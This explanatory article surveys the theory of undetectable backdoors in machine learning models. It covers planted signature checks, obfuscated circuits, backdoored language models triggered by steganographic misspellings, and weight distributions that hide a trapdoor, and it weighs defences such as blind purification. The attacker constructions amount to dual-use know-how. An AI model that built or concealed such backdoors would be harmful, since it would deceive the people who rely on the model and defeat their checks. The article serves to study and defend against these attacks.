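# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning models and the limits of removing them without detection

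## Planted backdoors, undetectability and blind purification

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a planted mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret change the model's output on chosen inputs. On all other inputs the model behaves like a clean one. The risk exists because training takes data, hardware and expertise, so most organisations hire a provider or download a pretrained model instead of training their own. Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists such transfers among the significant risks of using AI. In 2022 cryptographers proved that there are backdoors that no efficient test can detect. That result shifted attention to purification, which is any operation a defender applies to a suspect model to disable a possible backdoor. Purification is blind when the defender applies it without first finding out whether the model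 has a backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that gets a loan classifier from an outside company called Snoogle. The classifier uses a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount to approve or refuse the loan. The bank can easily estimate the classifier's error rate to within about one percentage point by testing it on 10,000 past applications that Snoogle never saw.

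Such a test covers only ordinary applications. Snoogle may have built the classifier so that a particular change to the last few bits of the requested amount turns any refusal into an approval, and may sell that change to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service. If one in 2^128 possible applications activates this backdoor, a million random test applications have about a 3 in 10^33 chance of including one that does. The bank would see excellent accuracy whether or not the backdoor exists.

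### Attacks and detectors before 2022

Researchers had studied backdoors for several years before anyone defined what it would mean to hide one completely. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which some researchers published an attack, such as BadNets, and others responded with a defence, such as spectral signatures (a search for statistical traces of corrupted training data). "Undetectable" in this literature meant that a backdoor had got past the detectors available at the time, so a later detector might still find it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the cryptographers behind the 2022 result, told Quanta Magazine (*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*) that the situation reminded him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s, when people built systems that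 worked but had no theory of why they were secure.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that no detector can work against all attackers without assuming something about them, except where the data can take very few values. Many detectors built for one kind of attack do succeed against that kind, but an attacker who learns a detector's assumptions can try to violate them.

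### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The 2022 definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which draws labelled examples from a data distribution and returns a classifier h that outputs +1 or −1 (approve or refuse, for the bank). A backdoor for Train consists of two additional algorithms that must both run efficiently.

- Backdoor is also a training algorithm. It returns a classifier ĥ together with a backdoor key, bk, which the attacker keeps.
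- Activate takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns a triggered input x′ such that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and ĥ(x′) = −ĥ(x).

The number γ limits how far the trigger may move the input, under a fixed distance measure. Without that limit, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, since anyone can turn a refusal into an approval by submitting a much richer person's application. For models that return a score between −1 and +1 instead of a decision, the attacker chooses one of those two extremes and Activate must bring the score close to it.

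In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) liken the key to a password and begin with a crude scheme that already fits this definition. The model checks the lowest-order bits of its input. If they contain the password and a desired answer, it returns that answer; otherwise it runs the original classifier. This scheme fails the requirement of undetectability because anyone who opens the code will notice the check, and it fails non-replicability because anyone who reads the password there can use it on any input.

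### What "undetectable" means

Train and Backdoor both use random numbers, for instance to set a network's initial weights, so each produces a distribution of models. Undetectability is a statement about these two distributions, and it always refers to a particular Train. Picture a tester, an algorithm A that receives a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model backdoored. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(ĥ) = 1]|.

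A tester that flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.9, the difference between the two rates. The advantage is zero if the rates are equal. The distributions of clean and backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time tester has at most a negligible advantage.

"Polynomial" and "negligible" are both defined relative to a security parameter n, which sets the size of the underlying cryptographic problem, much as key length does in encryption. A quantity is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) for all sufficiently large n. For example, 2^−n is negligible, although at n = 10 it is about 0.001, which is about ten million times larger than 1/n^10. From n = 59 onwards, 2^−n is the smaller of the two, and at n = 100 the values are about 8 × 10^−31 and 10^−20. 2^−n eventually falls below 1/p(n) for any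 other polynomial p as well.

This strictness matters in practice because a tester with a small advantage ε can generally reach a confident verdict about a trainer by examining about 1/ε² independently trained models. An advantage of 0.01 requires about ten thousand models, which a large auditor might be able to collect, while an advantage of 2^−100 requires about 10^60.

The guarantee is asymptotic. It describes what happens as n grows but, as the values at n = 10 show, gives no security level for a network of a particular size. To find that level, one has to estimate how much computation the best known attack needs at that size. The proofs also assume that certain computational problems are hard, which nobody has proved. As Goldwasser and colleagues note, the input has to be longer than n bits, so a short loan form limits an attacker to a smaller n than a photograph does.

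Versions of the definition differ in what the tester can see. In the black-box version, the tester can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while in the white-box version it receives the complete model, with all weights and connections. The terms describe the defender's access, not the attacker's. White-box undetectability is stronger, because anyone who has the weights can also run the model. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve black-box undetectability for any classifier by adding a hidden check for a digital signature, but they achieve white-box undetectability only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer.

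Which version matters depends on what the bank ordered. A bank with no experts, which accepts whatever model arrives and tests it on new data, is in the black-box position. A bank that prescribes the architecture and training procedure, and lacks only the computing power, can compare the weights with what that procedure should produce. A bank that downloads a finished model is between these two cases, because it has all the weights but no description of how clean weights would be distributed. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies this as a limit of the 2022 white-box proofs, which need a known random distribution to compare against, because pretrained models do not come with one. This limit does not help the bank, which also lacks the baseline that a detector would need.

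Statistical undetectability puts no limit on the tester's computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, require the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models, weights included, to tend to zero. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so it caps the advantage of every tester, even one with unlimited time. This cap is looser than the computational one because it need not be negligible. In their construction, where the first layer of the network compresses n input values to m, the distance shrinks roughly like √(m/n), and a simple test on the size of the first layer's weights comes close to attaining it. With m = 100 and n = 10,000, the square root is 0.1. A tester would learn little from one model of that size, but an auditor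 with several hundred from the same trainer might learn a good deal.

Statistic-access undetectability, which Goldwasser and colleagues define for completeness, is a much weaker notion despite its similar name. It concerns testers who see only averages, such as the model's expected error.

### Non-replicability

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help an observer make new ones. A customer who buys a cleaned profile from Snoogle has both the original application and its triggered version. If the customer can learn from this pair how to alter other applications, they can sell the same service.

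The formal definition compares two attackers. One has the model and may request triggered versions of many inputs, choosing each request based on earlier answers. The other has only the model. Each tries to produce two inputs that are close together but receive opposite outputs, and the definition requires that the first attacker succeed at most negligibly more often than the second. The first attacker's pair may not include a triggered input x′ that it received, because it could then succeed by pairing x′ with a nearby harmless input, without having learned anything.

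The MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026) give a shorter version, which requires that it be hard to find a nearby input that flips the output, given only the model. This version is easier to remember but too demanding in general, because many models have weak points that anyone can find, with or without a backdoor. The comparison between two attackers allows for such weak points.

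A backdoor can be white-box undetectable without being non-replicable, and vice versa. In the 2022 white-box construction for Random Fourier Features, a method that trains only the last layer of a network and leaves the earlier layers random, Activate adds the key to the input, so anyone with one triggered input and its original can recover the key by subtraction. The signature construction is non-replicable, but anyone who inspects the code can see its checking circuit. Kalavasis and colleagues later achieved both properties together, but only for models that honest trainers also scramble cryptographically after training.

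### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A triggered input looks much like an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Adversarial examples also occur in models nobody has tampered with, and geometry explains some of them. Choi and Wu give the argument for inputs of d independent random bits. Even if a classifier errs on only 1% of inputs, almost every input lies within roughly √d bit flips of an error. For a million bits, that is on the order of 1,000 flips.

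Unlike naturally occurring adversarial examples, planted backdoors come from an attacker, who can add one to a model whose training algorithm would otherwise have produced no adversarial examples. The trigger can also be far smaller than √d. In the 2022 constructions, it grows like d^ε, and the attacker can choose a small ε. This complicates robustness certification, because even if an ideal training algorithm returned only robust classifiers, an undetectable backdoor for it would yield a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from a robust one.

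The remaining difference is supposed to be that anyone may find a natural adversarial example by chance, whereas only the key holder can trigger the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper does not analyse how well an outsider could do without the key, and that for the Random Fourier Features construction an outsider can efficiently do better than the key holder. So proving that a backdoor is hidden does not prove that it gives its owner any special power.

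### Four aims of a defender

Discussions of defence often run together four tasks that differ in difficulty.

Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether a given model contains one, which can be possible without finding the trigger, the input or change to inputs that activates it. An engineer who reads the code of a signature-based backdoor may well spot the signature-checking circuit and reject the model. Yet Goldwasser and colleagues show that without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. Defences that first reconstruct the trigger and then train the model to ignore it would therefore fail against this backdoor, even after someone had noticed it.

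Removal means turning the suspect model into one that the attacker no longer controls. Discarding the model and training another always works, but it takes the effort the bank was trying to avoid. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) therefore require removal to use far fewer resources than training from scratch. They also want it to cover more than triggers. One of their examples is a tax office whose fraud-screening model always passes the returns of people on a secret list. Those people file ordinary returns, so a search for suspicious alterations would find none.

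The least ambitious aim is to correct individual answers. The defender leaves the model unchanged and computes a trustworthy output for one input at a time by querying the model at other inputs and combining the results. The backdoor remains in the file, but the bank no longer acts on the answers the backdoor controls. This can take far less work than producing a whole clean model, and it suits a defender who cares about a modest number of important decisions.

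### Washing without looking

In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding vulnerabilities in machine learning* (2022), Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 result, compared removing a backdoor without detecting it to using antibacterial gel against the coronavirus without checking whether it was needed. Goldwasser and colleagues credit him with the analogy and extend it to hand-washing, which removes germs that people cannot see. Washing without checking makes sense provided that it removes any germs that are present and does no harm if there are none.

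For a model, the second condition is easy to check because the bank can measure accuracy on its own records before and after the operation, and abandon the operation if too much accuracy is lost. The first condition is harder to check because the bank does not have the key and so cannot test whether it still works on the purified model. The bank has to rely instead on an argument about the operation itself, one that holds even if the attacker knew in advance how the bank would purify the model.

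## Backdoors built as hidden circuits

To judge whether an operation disables every possible backdoor, a defender needs to know how attackers can build them. The simplest provable designs leave the trained model unchanged and add a second computation beside it, which checks each input for a secret pattern. A switch then outputs the attacker's answer if the pattern is present and the model's answer otherwise. The designs differ in the choice of pattern and in how well they hide the check.

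### A parity checksum

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a version that uses no cryptography. The attacker takes a trained network N with d input values, divides those values into n groups I₁, …, Iₙ of nearly equal size, and draws a secret string v of n random bits, one for each group. Each input value counts as 1 if it is zero or positive and as 0 if it is negative. The parity of a group is 1 if the group holds an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The checksum c(x) equals 1 exactly when

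parity of group Iᵢ = vᵢ, for every i from 1 to n.

The attacker also picks one input value, x_out, to specify the desired output. The backdoored network N′ returns N(x) when c(x) = 0 and the sign of x_out when c(x) = 1.

For example, suppose an input has twelve values in three groups of four, and the secret bits are 1, 0 and 1. If the values' sign bits include three ones in the first group, one in the second and two in the third, the groups' parities are 1, 1 and 0. The attacker flips one sign in the second group and one in the third, which makes the parities match the secret bits, so the checksum holds.

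For any fixed input, each group matches its secret bit with probability 1/2 over the random choice of v, so all the groups match with probability 2^−n. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a value of n such as 2,048, for which the probability is about 3 × 10^−617. To activate the backdoor on purpose, the attacker flips one sign in each group that does not match and, if necessary, the sign of x_out. That takes at most n + 1 changes, and about half as many on average. Each changed value keeps its magnitude, so none becomes conspicuously large. With n = 2,048, the attacker changes at most 2,049 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, or about 1.4%.

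Each query to N′ rules out at most one of the 2^n possible strings v, so a tester that can only query N′ has at most a q/2^n chance of having passed the checksum after q queries, however much computing power it has. The checksum is therefore black-box undetectable without assuming that any problem is computationally hard.

A tester with the weights has a much easier task, because the network contains a block of parity gates that feeds a switch, and the tester can read v from that block. The backdoor is also replicable, even by an observer who has never seen the network. When triggered inputs are written as strings of signs, they all satisfy the same n linear equations. An observer who has collected roughly d varied triggered inputs can therefore recover both the groups and v with ordinary linear algebra.

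### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature scheme supplies a pattern that differs from one input to the next. Its three algorithms are Gen, which produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk; Sign, which uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message; and Verify, which uses vk to accept or reject a message with its signature. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if no efficient party can produce a new valid pair of message and signature with more than negligible probability, even after obtaining signatures on many messages of its choice. "Strongly" means that a new signature on an old message also counts as a forgery. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Bogdanov and colleagues call the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption.

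The attacker reads every input as a triple (w, y, σ). Here w is the bulk of the input, y is a single bit that encodes the desired answer, and σ is a block of n bits with room for a signature. Given an honestly trained model h, the backdoored model is

ĥ(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y, if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts;

ĥ(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

The backdoor key is sk. To activate the backdoor, the key holder leaves w unchanged, sets y to 0 for +1 or to 1 for −1, and writes the signature of (w, y) into the last block. At most n + 1 bits change, so the Euclidean distance between the original and the triggered input is at most √(n + 1). For a 512-bit signature, this bound is about 22.6.

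No efficient party can find an input on which ĥ and h differ, even with the complete description of ĥ. Suppose an efficient party F finds one with probability p. By the case formula, the two models can differ on (w, y, σ) only if Verify accepts, so F has produced a valid signature without ever having seen one. A forger who knows only vk could then train h, build ĥ from h and vk, run F on ĥ, and output whatever F finds. This forgery succeeds with probability p, so p must be negligible because the scheme is unforgeable.

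The backdoor is black-box undetectable because h and ĥ give identical answers until a tester submits an input with a valid signature. The tester's advantage in telling them apart is therefore at most the probability that one of its queries is a forgery. ĥ must also be about as accurate as h on real data, because if ordinary loan applications often carried valid signatures, someone could forge signatures by drawing applications at random.

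To see why the backdoor is non-replicable, suppose an observer who has bought many triggered inputs produces a pair of nearby inputs with opposite outputs. The definition bars the observer from reusing a purchased input, and an input with a new valid signature would be a forgery. So, except with negligible probability, neither input carries a valid signature, and the pair exploits a weakness that h already had. Someone with no triggered inputs could also have found that weakness by generating their own key pair, putting their verification key into the model, and running the observer's algorithm with triggered inputs they made themselves.

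This argument works because the signature covers w. Choi and Wu present a simplified version in which the last few coordinates hold both a message and its signature, and the message can be unrelated to the rest of the input. In that version, anyone who sees one triggered input can copy its last coordinates onto another input. Choi and Wu also point out a blind defence that takes little computation, overwriting those coordinates with random bits before every query. This works only if the defender knows where the attacker put the signature.

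Signature checks inside classifiers had an earlier, defensive use. Goldwasser and colleagues recount that Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody described a learning task in 2020 in which legitimate inputs carry signatures that the classifier verifies. As a result, no efficient attacker can find adversarial examples, even if they exist.

### What the weights give away

A neural network can carry out the verification without becoming noticeably deeper, because any circuit of simple logic gates has an equivalent network of the same depth. The attacker can also make the verification circuit shallow by including in the signature a transcript of each step Verify would take. The network then only has to check in parallel that each small step follows from the ones before it, and combine the results. The transcript makes the signature longer, which requires a larger change to the input. With some signature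 schemes based on lattice problems (questions about short vectors in regular grids of points), the backdoored version of a network of depth d has depth d or 4, whichever is larger.

A white-box tester can still see the check. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the lattice version would look more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove this. A tester who recognises the check can remove it along with the switch, which restores h exactly, but cannot activate the backdoor, because the weights contain only vk. The backdoor is therefore easy for a defence based on inspection to remove, although it survives most natural versions of gradient descent.

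Draguns and colleagues applied a related idea to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). As Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues explain in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), they compiled cryptographic functions into modules of a transformer, the network architecture behind most language models. The resulting backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that no polynomial-time adversary can trigger the hidden behaviour, even with full access to the weights. It falls short of white-box undetectability, which would also require that nobody could tell the weights from those of a clean model.

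### Making a program unreadable

To hide the check itself, the attacker needs a way to rewrite a program so that it computes the same thing but nobody can tell how, which cryptographers call obfuscation. Ideally, having the rewritten program would be no more useful than being able to query it. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, recounts the 2001 proof that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Someone who has the code can always run the program on that code, which someone who can only query it cannot do.

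Researchers then turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. An iO obfuscator takes a circuit and returns another that gives the same output on every input. If two circuits C₀ and C₁ have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient tester can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁) with more than negligible advantage. For example, one circuit might compute (a + b)² and the other a² + 2ab + b². If both were padded to the same size and obfuscated, no efficient tester could tell which formula the programmer had used.

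Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides as much as any efficient obfuscator can. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews this result. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed iO from assumptions that cryptographers consider well founded.

iO alone is not enough to hide a backdoor. Its guarantee covers only circuits that agree on every input, and a backdoored model disagrees with the clean one on triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore wrote in 2022 that iO was not strong enough to give white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues got around this by assuming that honest trainers also obfuscate their models before releasing them, and by designing a check that nobody can distinguish from one that never activates.

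### A check that may never activate

Kalavasis and colleagues first consider a design that fails. The attacker hides a satisfiable logical formula in the model and uses an assignment of true and false values that satisfies it as the password. Honest trainers hide a formula that no assignment satisfies. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is a famously hard problem, but this means only that no efficient algorithm solves it for every formula. For any particular satisfiable formula, a trivial tester with a satisfying assignment written into it can tell the two models apart. Undetectability requires a problem that is hard for every efficient tester when the attacker draws the instance at random.

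A pseudorandom generator provides one. It is a fixed public function G that stretches a random seed of λ bits into a string of 2λ bits that no efficient tester can tell from a truly random string. There are 2^(2λ) strings of that length but only 2^λ seeds, so a truly random string has a seed that produces it with probability at most 2^−λ, or about 3 × 10^−39 for λ = 128.

The attacker divides the input x into a main part x_C, room for a seed x_P, and room for a signature x_S. Let C be the circuit of the honest model and Ĉ the circuit that computes the attacker's answer. For a string r of 2λ bits, define

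C_r(x) = Ĉ(x_C), if G(x_P) = r and Verify(vk, x_C, x_S) accepts;

C_r(x) = C(x), otherwise.

The proof compares the obfuscated versions of three circuits.

- In the live circuit, r = G(s) for a random seed s that the attacker keeps. This is the backdoored model.
- In the dead circuit, r is a truly random string. Except with probability 2^−λ it has no seed, so no input ever activates the check.
- The clean circuit is C itself, with no check.

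If an efficient tester could tell the live circuit from the dead one after obfuscation, it could be used to tell the output of G from a random string, by building C_r from the string, obfuscating it and running the tester. The security of G rules this out. The dead circuit and the clean circuit give the same output on every input, except in the rare case where r has a seed, so iO guarantees that an efficient tester has at most a negligible advantage in telling their obfuscated versions apart. The tester's advantage in telling live from clean is at most the sum of its advantages in these two steps, so it is also negligible.

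The dead-to-clean step requires the two circuits to have equal size, but C is smaller because it has no check. Honest trainers must therefore pad their circuits before obfuscating them, with at least as many idle gates as an attacker's check would use. This requirement, which the published proof leaves implicit, strengthens the assumption about honest behaviour, because the theorem does not apply to circuits that a firm obfuscates without such padding.

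The generator alone would give a replicable backdoor because every triggered input contains the same seed s. The signature prevents this because a buyer who learns s from one triggered application still cannot sign another.

### From network to circuit and back

iO works on Boolean circuits, which take and return bits, whereas a classifier takes real numbers. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore convert the trained network into a circuit, add the check if they are playing the attacker, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back into a network. The conversion procedures are efficient and public, and honest trainers use them too. So if someone could tell the final networks apart, they could also tell the obfuscated circuits apart, which the proof rules out.

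The circuit construction scales every input value to between 0 and 1 and keeps its first k binary digits. If the network's output never changes by more than L times the largest change in an input value, this rounding shifts the output by at most L/2^k. With L = 100 and k = 20, this bound is about 0.0001.

Converting the circuit back into a network is harder because a network built from the usual components is a continuous function, while the digits of a number jump. For instance, the first binary digit switches from 0 to 1 at exactly one half. A continuous network cannot read a digit reliably close to such a jump. For a model with n input values, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore have the network evaluate 2n + 1 copies of the input, each shifted by a slightly different tiny amount, and take the median of the results. At least n + 2 of the copies lie safely away from every jump. These copies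 form a majority, so the median lies within the range of their results. Activate returns a triggered input whose digits end exactly at position k, which places it on a jump, but the shifts move nearly all its copies off the jump without changing the secret digits.

The attacker stores the seed and the signature in the low-order digits and leaves the first k′ digits of every value unchanged, so no value moves by more than 2^−k′. Suppose a loan form has 20 numerical fields, and the attacker keeps the first 16 binary digits of each and overwrites the next 32. That gives 640 bits, enough for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. In an income field that runs from 0 to 1,000,000 dollars, the change would be at most about 15 dollars.

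A bank that rounds incomes to the nearest 100 dollars would erase such a trigger without knowing it was there. Kalavasis and colleagues concede that noise in the low-order digits defeats their specific attack, but argue that an attacker could modify it to get past a known defence. They base this expectation on the history of cryptographic attacks and defences and do not work out such a modification.

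### Language models

The same method extends to language models, with some loss. The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and the hidden check determines which one produces the output. Text already consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so the conversion to a circuit needs no rounding. But text has no low-order digits in which to put a seed.

Kalavasis and colleagues assume instead that there is a steganographic function, which takes a prompt and a string of secret bits and returns an altered prompt from which a decoding function recovers the bits. They do not construct this function, but they illustrate it with typing errors. A word in its standard spelling stands for 0, and a common misspelling of it stands for 1. A 128-bit seed would need 128 words that can carry a bit, and about 64 of them would be misspelled. A reader might well notice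 that many errors, and a spelling corrector in front of the model would remove them.

The language-model version also drops the signature. In a loan form, the high-order digits are a natural message to sign because the trigger does not alter them. Prompts have no such obvious division, and Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicability for future work. Without it, anyone who has a triggered prompt and the decoding function can read the seed and put it into other prompts. The backdoor keeps its full white-box undetectability because the proof does not use the signature.

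### The obfuscated baseline

The main objection to this result is that the models it counts as clean are also obfuscated, because the honest training algorithm ends with obfuscation. An obfuscated circuit converted back into a network looks nothing like an ordinarily trained network. If other suppliers deliver ordinary networks and Snoogle delivers an obfuscated one, the bank has reason to be suspicious before it runs any test.

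Goldwasser and colleagues had raised the same point about a 2021 construction by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, which combined indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) with signatures. It produces a model that fits its training data perfectly and misclassifies everything else, yet is indistinguishable from one that generalises well. Goldwasser and colleagues replied that such models are not undetectable in their sense, because natural training algorithms do not use an obfuscator.

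Kalavasis and colleagues answer that honest firms have good reasons to obfuscate their models, because released weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data. They note that software companies already protect products such as Microsoft Office by shipping machine code instead of source code. If firms routinely obfuscated their models, the setting of the theorem would be realistic.

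That comparison is weak in one respect, because shipping machine code is a heuristic measure with no proof behind it, and Buterin notes that people regularly break heuristic obfuscation. An obfuscated model would also be of little use to customers who want to build on it. Kalavasis and colleagues list it as an advantage that obfuscation can stop others from reusing parts of a network for new tasks, but many organisations download pretrained models to do that. The theorem therefore fits a firm that sells finished classifiers better than it fits the market for models that customers adapt.

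Even so, the result shows that if iO and one-way functions exist, testers with the full weights may still be unable to find a backdoor, however the model was trained before obfuscation.

### The cost of obfuscation

The other objection is that nobody can run the construction. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and in July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues still described them as far from practical. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* gives early estimates of the size of an obfuscated program. A 2014 analysis put it at about s^10.92 for a circuit of s gates, which later improved to s^5. Even at s^5, a circuit of a million gates, which is tiny by the standards of neural networks, would become a program of size 10^30.

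Newer methods bring the overhead close to proportional to s if there is a short logical proof that the two circuits agree on every input. For the backdoor, this requires a short proof that no seed generates the string r in the dead circuit. Whether such a proof exists depends on the generator, so the improvement does not automatically apply to the backdoor.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, estimates that the most conservative obfuscation schemes would run for longer than the lifetime of the universe. He judges a newer scheme to be much faster but still infeasible. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, start from functional encryption, a form of encryption whose keys reveal only a chosen function of the hidden data. Earlier schemes of this type needed an enormous amount of computation to turn functional encryption into indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).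 Suegami and colleagues estimate that their method performs this step at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster. The step now takes less than 10^−31 per cent of the estimated total running time, and the functional encryption itself takes almost all the rest.

The speed also depends on less tested assumptions, including one that Suegami and colleagues introduce for the purpose. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) state that all current lattice-based candidates for iO rest on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. In their view, the most pressing open question in the area is whether any iO can withstand quantum computers. If an assumption behind the backdoor were broken, the proof that the dead and clean circuits look alike would no longer hold, but the bank would not automatically gain a working detector.

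PSE's *Machina iO* project, which aims to make Diamond iO practical, set a target of the third quarter of 2026 for obfuscating programs with at least 64 bits of input. Its roadmap describes this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. In the loan example above, the seed and signature alone take up 640 bits.

Kalavasis and colleagues left open whether heuristic obfuscation could make their backdoor practical. The most relevant candidate since then is local mixing, which Vitalik Buterin describes in *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026). It adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles them, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. As with hash functions, its credibility depends on years of attempted attacks, and it has no reduction to a well-studied hard problem. Buterin calls it a wild and risky bet because many similar attempts have failed. A backdoor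 hidden this way would be undetectable only in the older sense that no known method finds it.

The table sets out what each construction needs and achieves.

| Construction | Assumption | Guarantee | What a white-box inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity checksum (Goldwasser and colleagues) | None | Black-box undetectable for any tester limited to polynomially many queries; replicable | The parity check and the secret bits |
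| Digital signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One-way functions exist | Black-box undetectable and non-replicable; no efficient party can find an input where the clean and backdoored models differ | The signature check and the verification key, but not the signing key |
| Cryptographic transformer modules (Draguns and colleagues) | The compiled cryptographic functions are secure | Unelicitable, even with access to the weights | Weights that are not fully indistinguishable from clean ones |
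| Obfuscated classifier (Kalavasis and colleagues) | One-way functions and iO exist; honest trainers also pad and obfuscate | White-box undetectable and non-replicable | An obfuscated circuit in network form, whether or not there is a backdoor |
| Obfuscated language model (Kalavasis and colleagues) | As for the classifier, plus a steganographic function | White-box undetectable; replicable | An obfuscated circuit in network form, whether or not there is a backdoor |

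## Backdoors hidden in the random numbers used in training

A client can try to rule out hidden circuits by prescribing the architecture, the data and the training algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a provider can follow all three instructions and still plant a backdoor. Training also needs random numbers, for instance as initial weights, and a dishonest provider can choose these instead of drawing them fairly. A precedent in cryptography is Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random number generator that contained a backdoor.

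The method replaces the honest distribution of random weights with one that has a trapdoor. Someone with the key can control how the weights respond to an input, yet no efficient test can tell the two distributions apart. The provider runs the rest of the training honestly and can even show the client the random numbers it used, because they look fair.

### Flipping every Fourier feature

The main construction targets Random Fourier Features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 as a fast approximation to classifiers that compare each input with the training examples. The network has one hidden layer of m units. For each unit i, the algorithm draws a weight vector gᵢ of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, one for each input value, and a phase bᵢ between 0 and 1. The unit computes the feature

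φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where the inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training fits only the output weights w₁, …, wₘ of the classifier

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)).

To plant the backdoor, the attacker first draws a secret vector bk, the backdoor key. The attacker then draws weight vectors that look Gaussian but satisfy

⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ = kᵢ + 1/2 + eᵢ,

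where kᵢ is a whole number that can differ from unit to unit and eᵢ is a tiny error. Everything else follows the prescribed algorithm. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds bk to the input, with the following effect on each feature.

1. Inner products add up, so ⟨gᵢ, x + bk⟩ = ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + kᵢ + 1/2 + eᵢ.
2. The angle inside the cosine therefore grows by 2πkᵢ + π + 2πeᵢ.
3. The term 2πkᵢ is a whole number of full turns, which leaves the cosine unchanged.
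4. The term π is half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign.

This gives

φᵢ(x + bk) = −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ + eᵢ)) ≈ −φᵢ(x).

If ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is 7.5, for example, the angle advances by seven and a half turns. All m features change sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classification flips.

The errors eᵢ matter only for inputs very close to the decision boundary. Each error is at most d^−b, for a constant b that the attacker chooses. If the squares of the output weights add up to 1, the errors shift the weighted sum by at most 2π√m · d^−b. With d = 1,000, m = 10,000 and b = 3, this bound is about 6 × 10^−7. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the weighted sum is never extremely close to zero, so a large enough b makes the flip certain. Where this assumption fails, the input is so near the boundary that standard methods for finding adversarial examples would flip its classification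 anyway.

The backdoor works with any method of fitting the output weights, including a robust one requested by the client. This is because the trigger negates every feature, and a classifier of this form must give opposite answers to a list of features and its negative.

### Gaussian pancakes

The attacker's weight vectors lie in thin parallel layers stacked along the direction of the key, so cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are 1/‖bk‖ apart, where ‖bk‖ is the key's length. A key of length 40 gives about 40 layers per standard deviation. The attacker can, in effect, take a fair weight vector and move it to the nearest layer, a distance of at most 1/80. This hardly changes the mean or variance in any direction, so spectral defences, which look for directions of unusual variance, find nothing.

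The proof that no other efficient test succeeds rests on a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. A tester receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random Gaussian vector and z is a number between 0 and 1. Either z is simply random, or there is a hidden unit vector s such that

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where γ is a scale factor, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The tester must decide which is the case. If one keeps only the pairs with z close to 1/2, the hidden-vector case leaves vectors y for which γ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a half-integer. Those are the pancake weights, with γs as the key.

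Bruna and colleagues proved that if γ is at least twice the square root of the dimension, an efficient solver for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of problem being hard.

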